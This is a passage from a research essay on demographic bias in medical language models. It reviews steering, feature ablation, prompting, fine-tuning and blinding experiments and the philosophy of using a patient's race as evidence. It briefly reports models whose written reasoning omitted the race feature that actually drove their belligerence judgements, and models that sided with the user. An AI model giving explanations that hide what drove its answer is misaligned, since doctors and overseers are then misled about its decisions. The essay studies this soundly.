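| Instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39 | 38 |
| Training on preferred answers | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |

The model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic at first but less toxic after every correction. Steering made the biggest difference. It finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that represents toxicity and moves the numbers away from it as the model writes. Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering did little damage. Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan text and became less effective above that.

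The explanation offered by Li and colleagues is that a model represents a rare concept poorly. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length one, they measure its *entanglement* with other concepts as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

An entanglement value near 0 means that the concept has its own direction. A value near 1 means that it nearly shares a direction with something else, so steering the model away from the concept also disturbs the other. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern became less entangled as it became more common in the training data. In the larger models, simple classifiers detected toxic text from the models' internal numbers more accurately when the training text included 4chan.

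If demographic references work the same way, a model trained on scrubbed text would have only a blurred representation of race, so developers would struggle to find and correct any racial bias it learned through proxies. The insertion experiment in *Aligned but Blind* copied a representation of race from one prompt to another, which depended on that representation being clear.

The analogy between toxic language and demographic references is loose, however. Toxic language is almost always unwanted, so a developer can steer a model away from it everywhere. Information about a patient's group is sometimes essential, and doing the same with it would amount to representation erasure. Most demographic references are also neutral. The medical counterpart of 4chan is a prejudiced remark about Black patients, not the word "Black" in a sentence about sickle cell disease. Li and colleagues leave open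 whether their result extends beyond toxicity.

The benefit of training on bad data probably does not extend to facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it doesn't apply to precise knowledge from a small number of documents, and their filtering of dangerous biology was effective. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained without medical words was easier to train to refuse medical questions than an ordinary model. They explain that the model only had to separate words it had learned from words it hadn't, which is impossible with toxic text because it mostly uses ordinary words.

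But their filtered models were worse than ordinary ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. By the same reasoning, a model trained without demographic references could probably learn to decline any question that mentions race, but it would have more trouble distinguishing a sound question about sickle cell screening from one that assumes Black people have thicker skin.

Adding good examples to training data may work better than deleting bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than filtering out discussion of badly behaved ones. Many of the added documents described an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A medical equivalent would be a text that states the claim that Black people have thicker skin and explains why it is false. A developer could include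 such a text only if the training data kept its race terms.

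## Can harmful associations be reduced while useful ones are kept?

The alternatives to deletion leave the words in place and are meant to change how they affect a model's output. In the invented emergency note, the word "Black" should make a model suggest sickle cell disease sooner without changing how much pain relief it recommends.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, give this aim a mathematical form. Let f be a part of the model's internal activity that represents a group, and T a task. The effect of f on the task is

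IE(T, f) = log p(answer, with f) − log p(answer, with f switched off)

This effect should be zero when the group is irrelevant to the task and nonzero when it is relevant. Medicine needs a stricter rule for the relevant cases, because an effect can be real but far too large. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked the open model OLMo to invent patients with multiple sclerosis. Women made up 94% of the invented patients, compared with about 76% of real ones. Sex is relevant here and affects the answer, so the model meets Shan and Mueller's condition even though it exaggerates the share of women.

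Whether race or ancestry is relevant also depends on the question and on what else the doctor knows. High blood pressure in pregnancy is more common among Black women, so race may help a doctor decide whom to monitor, but it doesn't help determine whether a patient's notes contain signs of the condition. Ancestry is much less useful for predicting the risk from carbamazepine once the patient's genotype is available. A list that only pairs groups with diseases would not account for either factor.

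Researchers currently write their own lists of which demographic associations are medically relevant. *CLIMB* (2024), a test of bias in diagnosis, treats some diagnoses as specific to particular groups. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* tells developers to check that no training question involves a justified difference between groups, such as one involving pregnancy. Pregnancy is an easy case, but a list based on the textbooks of 2020 would also have marked race as relevant to kidney function. MOBERT avoided such judgements by changing only pronouns for occupations, but grammatical rules can't distinguish a sound link between race and disease from an unsound one.

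### Finding the group inside the model

A model's internal numbers come without labels. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that translates them into *features*, many of which people can interpret. For each token, it converts the model's list of numbers h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original:

h ≈ Wz + b

Training adjusts W and b to make the rebuilt numbers accurate while keeping most of z at zero, so only a few features represent each token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. They can then switch the feature off by setting its entry in z to zero, or strengthen it by raising the entry, and see how the model's answer changes.

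A feature's label depends on which passages the researchers read. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements.

Shan and Mueller used this method on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They asked it to match 400 names with a race or gender, which requires knowledge of groups, and to do the same for 41 jobs, which they counted as stereotyping. They then switched off the 100 features in each layer that had most influenced its answers about names. Gender bias in the job task fell by 6.1%, and recognition of gender from names improved by 0.8%. Racial bias in the job task fell by 34.2%, but recognition of race from names worsened by 2.1%. These results are encouraging, but the improvement for race was uneven because the model's answers became less skewed for engineers and sheriffs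 and more skewed for janitors and carpenters.

The same method failed when the model had to match jobs with levels of education. Switching off the most influential features increased the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for nearly every job. Shan and Mueller call this *prior collapse*: the model gives a common answer because it has lost the information it used to tell jobs apart. Choosing features by how closely their activity tracked the education labels reduced the bias by 30.7%. But when they chose features this way for race, one version made recognition from names 14.5% worse and hardly reduced the bias.

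The education task is the closest of these to medicine because the researchers compared the model's answers with US labour statistics, much as one would compare a medical model's answers with real disease rates. For race and gender, they counted a model as unbiased if it assigned every group to a job equally often. The failure on education therefore suggests that switching off features could make a model's knowledge of base rates less accurate even where it reduces stereotypes.

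### One feature for race, prison and cocaine

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace searched two sizes of Gemma 2 for features that predict a patient's race from hospital discharge summaries. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature was the one described earlier, which responds to "African American" but also to mentions of cocaine and incarceration.

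To test whether the feature affects decisions, the researchers strengthened it while the models read 500 accounts of hospital stays, and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. Race did not appear in any of the models' written reasoning. In one example, the reasons given were the patient's stress, anxiety and medication.

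The word "Black" alone in a record would probably have a much smaller effect, because Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength that produced the most "yes" answers without degrading the text. The contrast with the White feature is still good evidence that the models associate Black patients in particular with belligerence.

They then tried switching the feature off. They had the models invent 500 patients for each of three conditions and counted how many were Black.

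| Condition | No intervention | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Fibroids (benign growths in the womb) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching the feature off worked better than the instruction. But the researchers treated a lower percentage of Black patients as better and set no target, so a model that never invented a Black patient would get a perfect score, even for fibroids, which are more common in Black women.

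The method did little in more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models real hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. They also used written cases in which the patient needed pain relief. They stated the patient's race as Black or White and compared how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no". Race made a statistically significant difference in all five combinations of task and model. Switching off every feature they had identified as racial, seven in one model and nine in the other, changed the preference by 0.01% to 2.9%. The racial gap narrowed slightly in two combinations and stayed the same in three.

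Adding one sentence that told the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial gap in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, the cocaine task, it overcorrected, and the model's responses showed more suspicion of White patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in real notes, information about race is scattered and mixed with clinical information. The experiments on OLMo support this. Ahsan and colleagues could change an invented patient from female to male every time by replacing the model's activity for one token in one middle layer and amplifying it. The patient's race depended on several layers, and the researchers could change it only some of the time.

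Even gender associations are hard to remove selectively. The researchers copied the model's activity for the word "prostate" into sentences about nurses, secretaries and other jobs that the model had continued with "she". The model then wrote about a man in 25 of 26 sentences. Its medical knowledge about prostates and its stereotypes about nurses seem to use the same internal representation of maleness, so erasing that representation would damage both. A selective method would have to break the link between maleness and particular jobs but keep the link between maleness and the prostate.

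*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) describes a newer technique that also intervenes in a model's internal activity during clinical tasks. It reports that the technique reduced but did not eliminate errors caused by irrelevant features such as gender, and recommends further validation before clinical use.

### Instructions

Prompt instructions are the cheapest tool, and they work on commercial models whose weights are secret. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested a popular instruction, to reason step by step, on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote eight versions of each of 286 radiology cases, differing only in race and sex, and compared the models' diagnostic accuracy across them. A basic prompt produced ten significant differences between groups. Telling the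 model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results produced four, and step-by-step reasoning produced none. Overall accuracy was about the same with all three.

Step-by-step reasoning may have had little bias to remove, despite its apparent success. Horiuchi and colleagues made 288 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and 14 were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. They also acknowledge that some of the differences could reflect sound epidemiology.

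Instructions to be fair can make a model less accurate. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024) tested models on difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to avoid bias nearly eliminated its skew between ethnic groups, which went from −0.68 to 0.06 on the paper's measure, where zero means no skew. It also lowered accuracy by almost 4 percentage points for both men and women. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning brought accuracy to 1.7 points above the original for men and 0.5 points below it for women. Other models responded differently, and no instruction was best for all of them.

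### Retraining on swapped cases

Benkirane and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on cases in which they had varied the patient's gender and ethnicity in balanced numbers. This almost removed the skew between genders, reducing it from −0.25 to −0.02, but the skew between ethnic groups reversed direction and became slightly larger, going from −0.49 to 0.60. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy for each group and its accuracy for patients whose ethnicity was not given.

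| Patient's stated ethnicity | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

With balanced training data, diagnoses for Black patients went from the most accurate to the least accurate, and the gap between the best and worst results grew from about 6 points to 8.

Fine-tuning made the model's accuracy for men and women more equal, partly because stating either gender now reduced accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the model was more accurate for men and women than for patients of unstated gender. Afterwards, it was less accurate for men and women than for those patients, by 3.5 points for men and 2.5 for women.

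*Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* instead uses a second model, the teacher, to answer a medical question that mentions no demographics. The model being trained answers the same question twice with a randomly chosen demographic group added, and learns to prefer whichever answer is closer to the teacher's. Training on about 1,500 questions reduced the differences between groups in all four models tested. Accuracy on 500 questions about research abstracts did not fall much.

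Both kinds of retraining teach a model that the patient's group should never change the answer. When the group does matter, this does the same harm as input blinding. Neither experiment measured that harm. Benkirane and colleagues left out cases about pregnancy and women's health, and the 500 questions tested general biomedical knowledge. A developer could add training questions whose answers should depend on the group, as Pan and colleagues did with *DART*, but someone would then have to decide which questions those are.

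### Supplying the real figures

Models often misjudge how much disease rates differ between groups. A hospital could supply the rates through *retrieval*, in which a program looks up relevant information and adds it to the question. The model would then only have to apply Bayes' rule to the rates, without having to remember them.

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, the patient's stated demographics accounted for 70 percentage points of the variation in average scores across 28,800 simulated answers to a depression questionnaire, while the choice of model accounted for only 1.5. The models therefore relied heavily on demographics, but their scores were too high. Real averages for each group might help a model correct its scores.

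In the nearest experiments, models retrieved other kinds of information. Xing and Gouliev connected DeepSeek V3 to a web search and a collection of real cases with experts' lists of likely diagnoses. They changed the patient's race in ten emergency cases and compared where the model ranked the experts' top three diagnoses. The average difference between racial groups fell from 0.26 to 0.16 places. However, one of the 60 comparisons between groups was statistically significant with retrieval, while none was without it. The collection may also have included the test cases, which would have let the model copy the experts' lists regardless of the patient's race.

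Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, had models retrieve passages from research abstracts, textbooks and Wikipedia. They then asked each question several times, changing the demographic group each time, and used the most common answer for every group. For one small DeepSeek model, the largest gap in accuracy between groups fell from 13 percentage points to 7. But the model answered only 22.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A majority vote is also a poor way to preserve useful associations, because when the right answer differs for women and men, it gives one of them the wrong answer.

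Supplying disease rates in a table would cause other problems. The figures may cover only broad categories such as "Asian", which are nearly useless for carbamazepine. A model might also count the same evidence twice, for example by raising its estimate of high blood pressure because a patient is Black when the record already contains reliable readings. Someone would also have to decide which diseases and groups to include. But a table is much easier to inspect than a model. Doctors can read it, dispute a row and delete it when the science changes, as they did with race in the kidney formula.

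### Answering twice

A *two-pass design* would combine blinding with the full record:

1. A program removes the demographic references, and the model answers.
2. The model receives the full record along with its blind answer. It may change the answer only if it names the demographic fact that matters and explains why.
3. The doctor sees both answers and the explanation.

With the emergency note, the blind answer might mention sickle cell disease as one of several possibilities. On the second pass, the model could move it up the list because of the patient's race and suggest a pregnancy test because of her age and sex. A doctor can check both reasons. If the model instead recommended less pain relief, it would have to give a reason, and the doctor would see that the recommendation had changed.

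There seems to be no published clinical test of this design. The closest experiment is in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). Christian and Mazor gave models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and varied the person's race (four options) and gender (two options). They also had each model answer with race and gender removed, and measured how far its other answers were from this blind answer. In the table, a distance of 1 means that the odds of answering "yes" differ by a factor of about 2.7.

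| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| To ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| To answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| To consider only a redacted version, after reading the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave without the demographic information, although most reduced the average advantage of one group over another. The models could not accurately predict what they would have answered without that information. A second pass alone, in which a model reads the full record and tries to reconstruct a blind judgement, would therefore not replace hiding the demographic references.

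When the researchers showed each model the answer from a copy of itself that had read only the redacted text, the model nearly always adopted it. The distance fell below its level with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. The redaction has to be reliable, though. When the models redacted the text themselves, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of cases and Qwen in 65% to 78%, depending on the instruction. A hospital should use a separate program for redaction.

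In the experiment's second set of cases, the models had to judge a dispute between the user and someone else. They overruled the blind answer more often when it went against the user. This bias towards the user was visible only because the experiment recorded both answers.

In medicine, the models' tendency to adopt the blind answer could be a weakness. Christian and Mazor chose decisions in which race and gender should never matter, so agreeing with the blind copy was always right. A medical model that adopted the blind answer as readily would keep a blind diagnosis even when the patient's age or ancestry showed it was wrong. Requiring a justification for every change might make this worse. The opposite error is also possible, since GPT-5.6 Luna rated group membership as relevant to almost every question about affirmative action when asked directly.

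The justifications are not trustworthy by themselves, as the belligerence experiment showed. A model could also justify a biased change with a respectable but outdated claim about race. Comparing the two answers is more reliable, because only the demographic references have changed. The hospital would still need to repeat the blind pass several times to learn how much the answer varies by chance. The comparison also can't reveal bias that entered through proxies, such as a mention of prison, because these affect both answers.

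A proper test would need cases in which the patient's group matters and cases in which it doesn't. The questions excluded from FairMedQA could supply many of the cases where it matters, and the questions that were kept could supply the cases where it doesn't. Researchers could then count how often the second pass corrects a wrong blind answer and how often it makes a right one wrong.

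## Is it wrong to use a patient's group as evidence?

A trial of the two-pass design could test whether demographic facts make a model's diagnoses more accurate, but not whether anyone ought to use those facts. Some philosophers think a judgement about a person can fit the evidence and still wrong them. Others think a doctor who ignores relevant evidence about a patient is the one acting unfairly.

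Suppose the woman in the emergency note has a 2% chance of having sickle cell disease based on her symptoms alone, and a 20% chance once her West African ancestry is considered. The doctor, or a model that advises the doctor, calls for a blood test whenever the chance is above 5%, so she gets the test only if her ancestry is considered. But a reader who notices that she is Black may also think she is more likely to be seeking drugs. Most people would call the second inference much worse than the first, and a good theory should explain why.

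### Gendler's dilemma

Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, argues that a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable". Gendler illustrates this with a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, and nearly all its attendants were Black, so the woman's guess that he was an attendant was insulting but not improbable.

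Her argument starts from the familiar point that people who ignore base rates, including base rates about people, misjudge evidence. But learning base rates also has a drawback, because the mind stores them as automatic associations that come up whether or not the person wants them. People who reject racism must therefore either neglect base rates or make an effort to suppress the associations that come with them.

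Gendler cites evidence for both halves of the dilemma. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that people accepted higher insurance prices for riskier neighbourhoods until they learned that the risk was linked to race. Jennifer Richeson and colleagues found that White students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a Black experimenter than after talking to a White one, especially if they readily associated Black people with negative words. (Psychologists have since struggled to reproduce mental fatigue of this general kind, so the second finding is less secure.)

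The dilemma doesn't settle what the doctor should do in the emergency case, but it describes the doctor's position well. A doctor who knows which groups have higher rates of sickle cell disease is more likely to order the test, but must also suppress the thought about drugs. A language model doesn't tire, but it has a similar problem. In Gemma 2, the feature that responded to "African American" also responded to cocaine and prison. Removing demographic references from the training data avoids the dilemma by also removing information about how common the disease is in each group.

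Some critics reply that people can know a stereotype without having it come to mind. According to *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism*, people can arrange their surroundings so that nothing triggers their stored associations. Input blinding similarly keeps a model from using stereotypes it has learned, but it also keeps the model from using the useful association, so the woman doesn't get her blood test.

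Forgetting the stereotypes would also have a moral downside. Madva's *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias* describes evidence that people who know more about common stereotypes show stronger implicit bias, even if they reject the stereotypes. But Madva's *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* points out that people who didn't know about stereotypes couldn't recognise when someone suffers because of one. Similarly, if scrubbing the corpus kept a model from learning the stereotype of the Black drug-seeker, the model couldn't warn a doctor that "keeps asking for stronger pain relief" may reflect it.

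Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, reject the dilemma altogether. They deny that rationality requires anyone to match an estimate about an individual to the rate observed in a group. In their example, a survey of 500 women who work at universities finds 150 faculty members and 350 administrative assistants. You then meet Mary, who is about to start a university job. In the usual Bayesian model, your opinion before the survey works like a number of imaginary earlier observations. If it is worth *a* faculty members and *b* assistants, then after the survey your estimate that Mary is on the faculty should be

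(a + 150) / (a + b + 500)

Two people can both follow the rules of probability and reach different estimates. Someone who starts with a = b = 1 will get 30%, while someone who thinks it worse to underrate women than to overrate them might start with a = 300 and b = 100, and will get 50%.

This freedom nearly disappears in medicine, where surveys are often large. If 10% of 100,000 people in a group have a disease, a starting opinion equivalent to having already seen 300 people with the disease and 100 without it moves the estimate only from 10% to 10.3%. Babic and Johnson King accept that enough evidence will eventually outweigh any reasonable starting opinion.

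They also compare the reluctant believer to a weather forecaster who would rather give a false alarm than miss a tornado. By that reasoning, a doctor could start with a high estimate of a patient's chance of having sickle cell disease, since missing it is worse than testing for it needlessly. But the doctor has already allowed for that by setting the threshold for a blood test as low as 5%, so raising the estimate as well would count the harm of a missed case twice.

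### How a true stereotype can mislead

Andy Egan accepts Gendler's dilemma and recommends fairness, even if it leads to some inaccuracy. Puddifoot replies in *Stereotyping Patients* (2019) that a doctor who took this advice could be negligent. Patients are entitled to a correct diagnosis, so a doctor can't treat them fairly while ignoring facts that would help to find it. In one of her examples, a patient has headaches, high blood pressure and a poor memory, which could have many causes. A doctor will think of lead poisoning much sooner if they know that the patient comes from a poor district with bad housing, in a city where such districts have had many cases of it.

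However, Puddifoot also argues that noticing a patient's group can make a diagnosis worse, even when the group's association with a disease is true. She describes an experiment by Gordon Moskowitz and colleagues, who showed doctors Black or White faces too briefly for the doctors to notice. After a Black face, the doctors were quicker to recognise the names of diseases that doctors associate with Black patients. Those diseases included sickle cell disease but also drug abuse, which a US survey found to be equally common among White people. Experiments with such brief images have a mixed record of replication, but even without the reaction times, the list of diseases shows that doctors had learned both a true association and a false one about the same group.

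Even a true association between a group and a disease can do harm. It may bring other associations to mind, so that a doctor who thinks of sickle cell disease also thinks of the patient as uncooperative and listens to her less. A hurried doctor may settle on the expected disease and never ask about symptoms that suggest a different one. The doctor may also read an ambiguous symptom as a sign of the expected disease, which Puddifoot calls "double book-keeping".

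In the emergency case, the patient's ancestry has already raised the odds of sickle cell disease to 1:4. Suppose she mentions a new symptom that is equally common in sickle cell disease and in the other likely causes of her pain. The odds should stay at 1:4. If the doctor treats the symptom as twice as likely under sickle cell disease because the patient is Black, the doctor counts her ancestry twice and raises the odds to 2:4, a probability of 33%.

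Puddifoot nevertheless opposes hiding the patient's group, for three reasons. Doctors usually have to meet and examine their patients, so they will discover the group anyway. They also need the group's base rates. And doctors who don't know the group will fall back on norms that suit the majority, so the patients whom blinding is meant to protect are the most likely to get a wrong diagnosis. Her point about meeting patients doesn't apply to a model that reads only records, but the other two do.

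She would prefer doctors to control these associations, and suggests giving them more time, because people seem better at correcting for a stereotype when they don't have to answer at once. She says it is an open empirical question how often doctors would do better without knowing the patient's group. The question is easier to answer for a model, because researchers can test it on the same case with and without that information.

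### Do moral stakes change how much evidence is enough?

*Moral encroachment* is the view that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence it needs. It builds on a similar idea about practical stakes. If your wife thinks she once saw the bank open on a Saturday, that may be enough for you to believe it will be open this Saturday. The same evidence may not be enough if you will face a penalty unless you pay in a cheque by then. Basu, in *The Specter of Normative Conflict* (2020), argues that the woman at the Cosmos Club needed better evidence than the colour of Franklin's skin, because her guess risked a moral wrong. If Basu is right, the belief was unjustified as well as unfair, and rationality and fairness don't conflict.

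The obvious objection is that a patient's risk does not fall because a belief about it is offensive. If 20% of patients like the woman in the note have sickle cell disease, how anyone feels about that figure doesn't change it. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner likewise holds that people should follow the evidence, according to Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020). In her view, racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence doesn't support them or because they rest on statistical mistakes, not because they are immoral. By that standard, it is irrational to suspect the woman of seeking drugs because she is Black if Black patients are no more likely to do so. But Gardiner's view doesn't settle what a doctor should do about an unflattering statistic that is true.

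Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, avoids the objection by distinguishing between giving a claim a high probability and *accepting* it, which means taking it for granted and no longer looking for evidence against it. In her view, moral harms limit only what a person may accept, not how probable they may think it is. If the evidence is merely statistical, they may accept a claim only if becoming certain of it would not change what it is best for them to do.

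Suppose, far too generously, that statistics made it 90% likely that the woman in the emergency department only wanted drugs. Let the harm of refusing pain relief to someone in real pain be 50, and the harm of giving it to a drug-seeker be 2. The expected harms are

refusing: 0.10 × 50 = 5

treating: 0.90 × 2 = 1.8

so the doctor should treat her. If the doctor were certain that she only wanted drugs, refusing would be better. Certainty would change the decision, so the doctor may not take the claim for granted, even at 90%.

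Bolinger adds that the harm of such a mistake depends on how often other people make it. One club guest who mistakes Franklin for an attendant does little damage, but when many people make the same mistake about Black men, it limits those men's chances in life, and each new mistake adds to that harm. A Black patient whom one doctor wrongly suspects may have met the same suspicion at other hospitals, and may put off coming back.

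The inference about sickle cell disease easily passes Bolinger's test because the doctor thinks the disease likely enough to check for, but doesn't accept that the patient has it. Bolinger imagines a guest who walks towards a man who looks like an attendant, knowing that all attendants wear nameplates and that any mistake will be obvious before either of them speaks. A blood test would reveal the doctor's mistake in the same way. A model could follow the same rule by giving a probability and recommending a test, without recording sickle cell disease as an established diagnosis.

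She also thinks a mistake wrongs someone less if they chose to send the signal that led to it. If Franklin had gone to a Halloween party dressed as an attendant, he would have had little reason to complain when someone handed him a coat check. Similarly, a patient who answers a question about ancestry on a form that explains the question's medical purpose has less reason to complain if the doctor uses the answer and turns out to be wrong.

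Some defenders of moral encroachment also apply it to probabilities. That version does face the objection, since a model would have to give an estimate below 20% when the true frequency is 20%. Basu acknowledges that the view also makes beliefs about Black people harder to justify than beliefs about White people. In a hospital, Black patients could wait longer for a diagnosis because their doctors need more evidence. She suggests that moral stakes can sometimes lower the standard of evidence instead.

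*Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* develops that suggestion. It draws on Sarah Moss's distinction between *risky* beliefs, which do significant harm only if they are false, and *costly* ones, which do harm either way. Failing to believe something can also be risky or costly. In the paper's example, James, a Black man, comes to an emergency room with shoulder pain after three other visits in a month. The doctor finds nothing wrong and doesn't believe him. The paper argues that the doctor should need less evidence to believe James than to believe Jack, a White man with the same history, because Black Americans' pain so often goes untreated. Jack also belongs to a group whose pain doctors undertreat, but only because he arrived at a certain time of day.

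A doctor or model could follow this advice only if the record gave the patient's race. But the comparison with Jack is hard to accept. If the two men are equally likely to be in pain, and would suffer equally from it, the doctor has as much reason to treat one as the other. The history of neglect is better understood as evidence about doctors, because it suggests that their doubts about Black patients' pain are often mistaken. That gives a doctor an ordinary reason to believe James, with no need for a special standard of evidence.

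### Treating patients as individuals

Many people who object to stereotyping say that it fails to treat someone as an individual. Basu quotes the philosopher Lawrence Blum, who calls being seen as an individual "an important form of acknowledgment of persons". She adds that it is wrong to form beliefs about people the way we do about planets, as objects to observe and predict.

Courts seem to share this intuition. Bolinger discusses a well-known example in which a bus injures someone in a town where one company owns 90% of the buses. It seems wrong to hold the company liable on that figure alone, yet acceptable to rely on a witness who is right 80% of the time. But unlike a court reaching a verdict, a doctor making a diagnosis blames nobody, and patients go to doctors partly to have their bodies observed and their illnesses predicted.

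Whether this demand rules out using a patient's group as evidence depends on what it means to treat someone as an individual. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks it means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On his view, a doctor who ignored the woman's ancestry would fail to treat her as an individual, and so would one who considered her ancestry but ignored her attacks since childhood.

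The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson connects the demand to autonomy. He thinks we should give proper weight to the choices by which people have shaped their lives, and shouldn't judge their likely choices in a way that belittles their ability to decide for themselves. This explains the difference between the two inferences better than Lippert-Rasmussen's account does. Nobody chooses a haemoglobin gene, so estimating the chance that the woman carries two copies of one doesn't judge her character. Suspecting her of lying to get drugs is a judgement about her choices, and basing it on her race ignores what she has done.

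Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018) examines the theory that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails to treat people as individuals, and finds it inadequate on every interpretation. The medical case suggests one reason to doubt the theory, since a doctor could study every detail of a patient's record and still speak to her with contempt.

Deborah Hellman, another legal scholar, holds that distinguishing between people is wrong when it *demeans* some of them, meaning that it treats them as having less worth than others. Whether an act demeans people depends on its social meaning, not on the person's intentions or the accuracy of their beliefs. A head teacher can seat pupils by surname without demeaning anyone, but seating Black pupils on one side of the hall and White pupils on the other is demeaning because of the history of segregation.

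In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues that equal predictive accuracy makes a score mean the same thing for each group. This is relevant to what a doctor should believe about a patient, but fairness usually concerns what the doctor then does. Dismissing the woman's pain as drug-seeking demeans her, but ordering a blood test because of her ancestry does not treat her as worth less than other patients. If anything, ordering it shows more concern for her than a policy under which nobody would look for her disease.

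So neither account rules out using a statistic for the patient's benefit, but Hellman's implies that good intentions are not enough. In the early 1970s several US states required Black people to take sickle cell tests, and some employers and insurers then discriminated against healthy carriers. The statistics behind these laws were sound and their declared purpose was to help, but the tests were compulsory and marked Black people as carriers of a defect. A hospital avoids both problems if it offers a test to one patient with pain and uses the result only to treat her.

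### Race as a label

A test that demeans nobody may still spread a mistaken idea of race. If doctors and models keep citing race as a reason for disease, people may conclude that races are natural biological kinds. This has already happened with the kidney formula, whose race term came with a false claim about muscle mass that several models repeated. Puddifoot quotes Michael Root on the higher death rates from tuberculosis, AIDS and diabetes among Black Americans: "The diseases are biological but the racial differences are not". Root attributes the higher rates to the effects of race on income, housing and health care.

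A good explanation can avoid much of this danger. The sickle cell gene is common in several parts of the world where malaria has been widespread, because carriers are partly protected against malaria. If a model gives this reason when it suggests the blood test, the reader learns something true about ancestry that contradicts the idea of a "Black disease". The danger is greater for differences that nobody fully understands, such as those in high blood pressure, because people are tempted to assume a biological cause.

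*Colour-blindness* is the ethical view that institutions should treat people without regard to race. Some of its supporters would also stop recording race so that the label can't be misused. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, one of its best-known critics, argues in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010) that segregation is a major cause of racial inequality in the United States, and that institutions can't undo it without taking race into account. Babic and Johnson King also warn that colour-blind policies can hide the present effects of past injustice. They argue that someone who never expects members of a disadvantaged group to have the disadvantages common in that group may overlook how these affect a person's life. Colour-blindness would have ruled out remedies such as the credit for lost waiting time on the kidney transplant list.

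A hospital can address both the worry that using race promotes false biology and the worry that ignoring it hides injustice, because they concern different uses of race. It can keep race for audits while its model relies on ancestry, genes or living conditions wherever the record includes them. Removing demographic references from training data prevents this separation because it removes the words for both uses.

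### Equality that helps nobody

*Levelling down* means making groups more equal by leaving some people worse off and nobody better off. Derek Parfit pointed out that if equality is good in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be in one way better than leaving only some people blind. Most people find this absurd. Some egalitarians, such as Larry Temkin, accept it but wouldn't recommend the change, because it would be much worse overall.

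Developers can level down by accident if they aim only to close a gap. Hoche and colleagues distinguish an *egalitarian* goal, which is to minimize the difference between the best-off and worst-off groups, from a *maximin* goal, which is to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. The invented figures below show how the two goals can lead to different choices.

| Model | Cases missed in group 1 | Cases missed in group 2 | Gap |
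|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Blinded record | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Full record, more training data on group 2 | 12% | 16% | 4 points |

A developer with the egalitarian goal would choose the blinded record, which doubles the missed cases in group 1 and doesn't reduce them in group 2. A developer with the maximin goal would choose the extra training data. This makes results slightly worse for group 1 but better for group 2, so it isn't levelling down.

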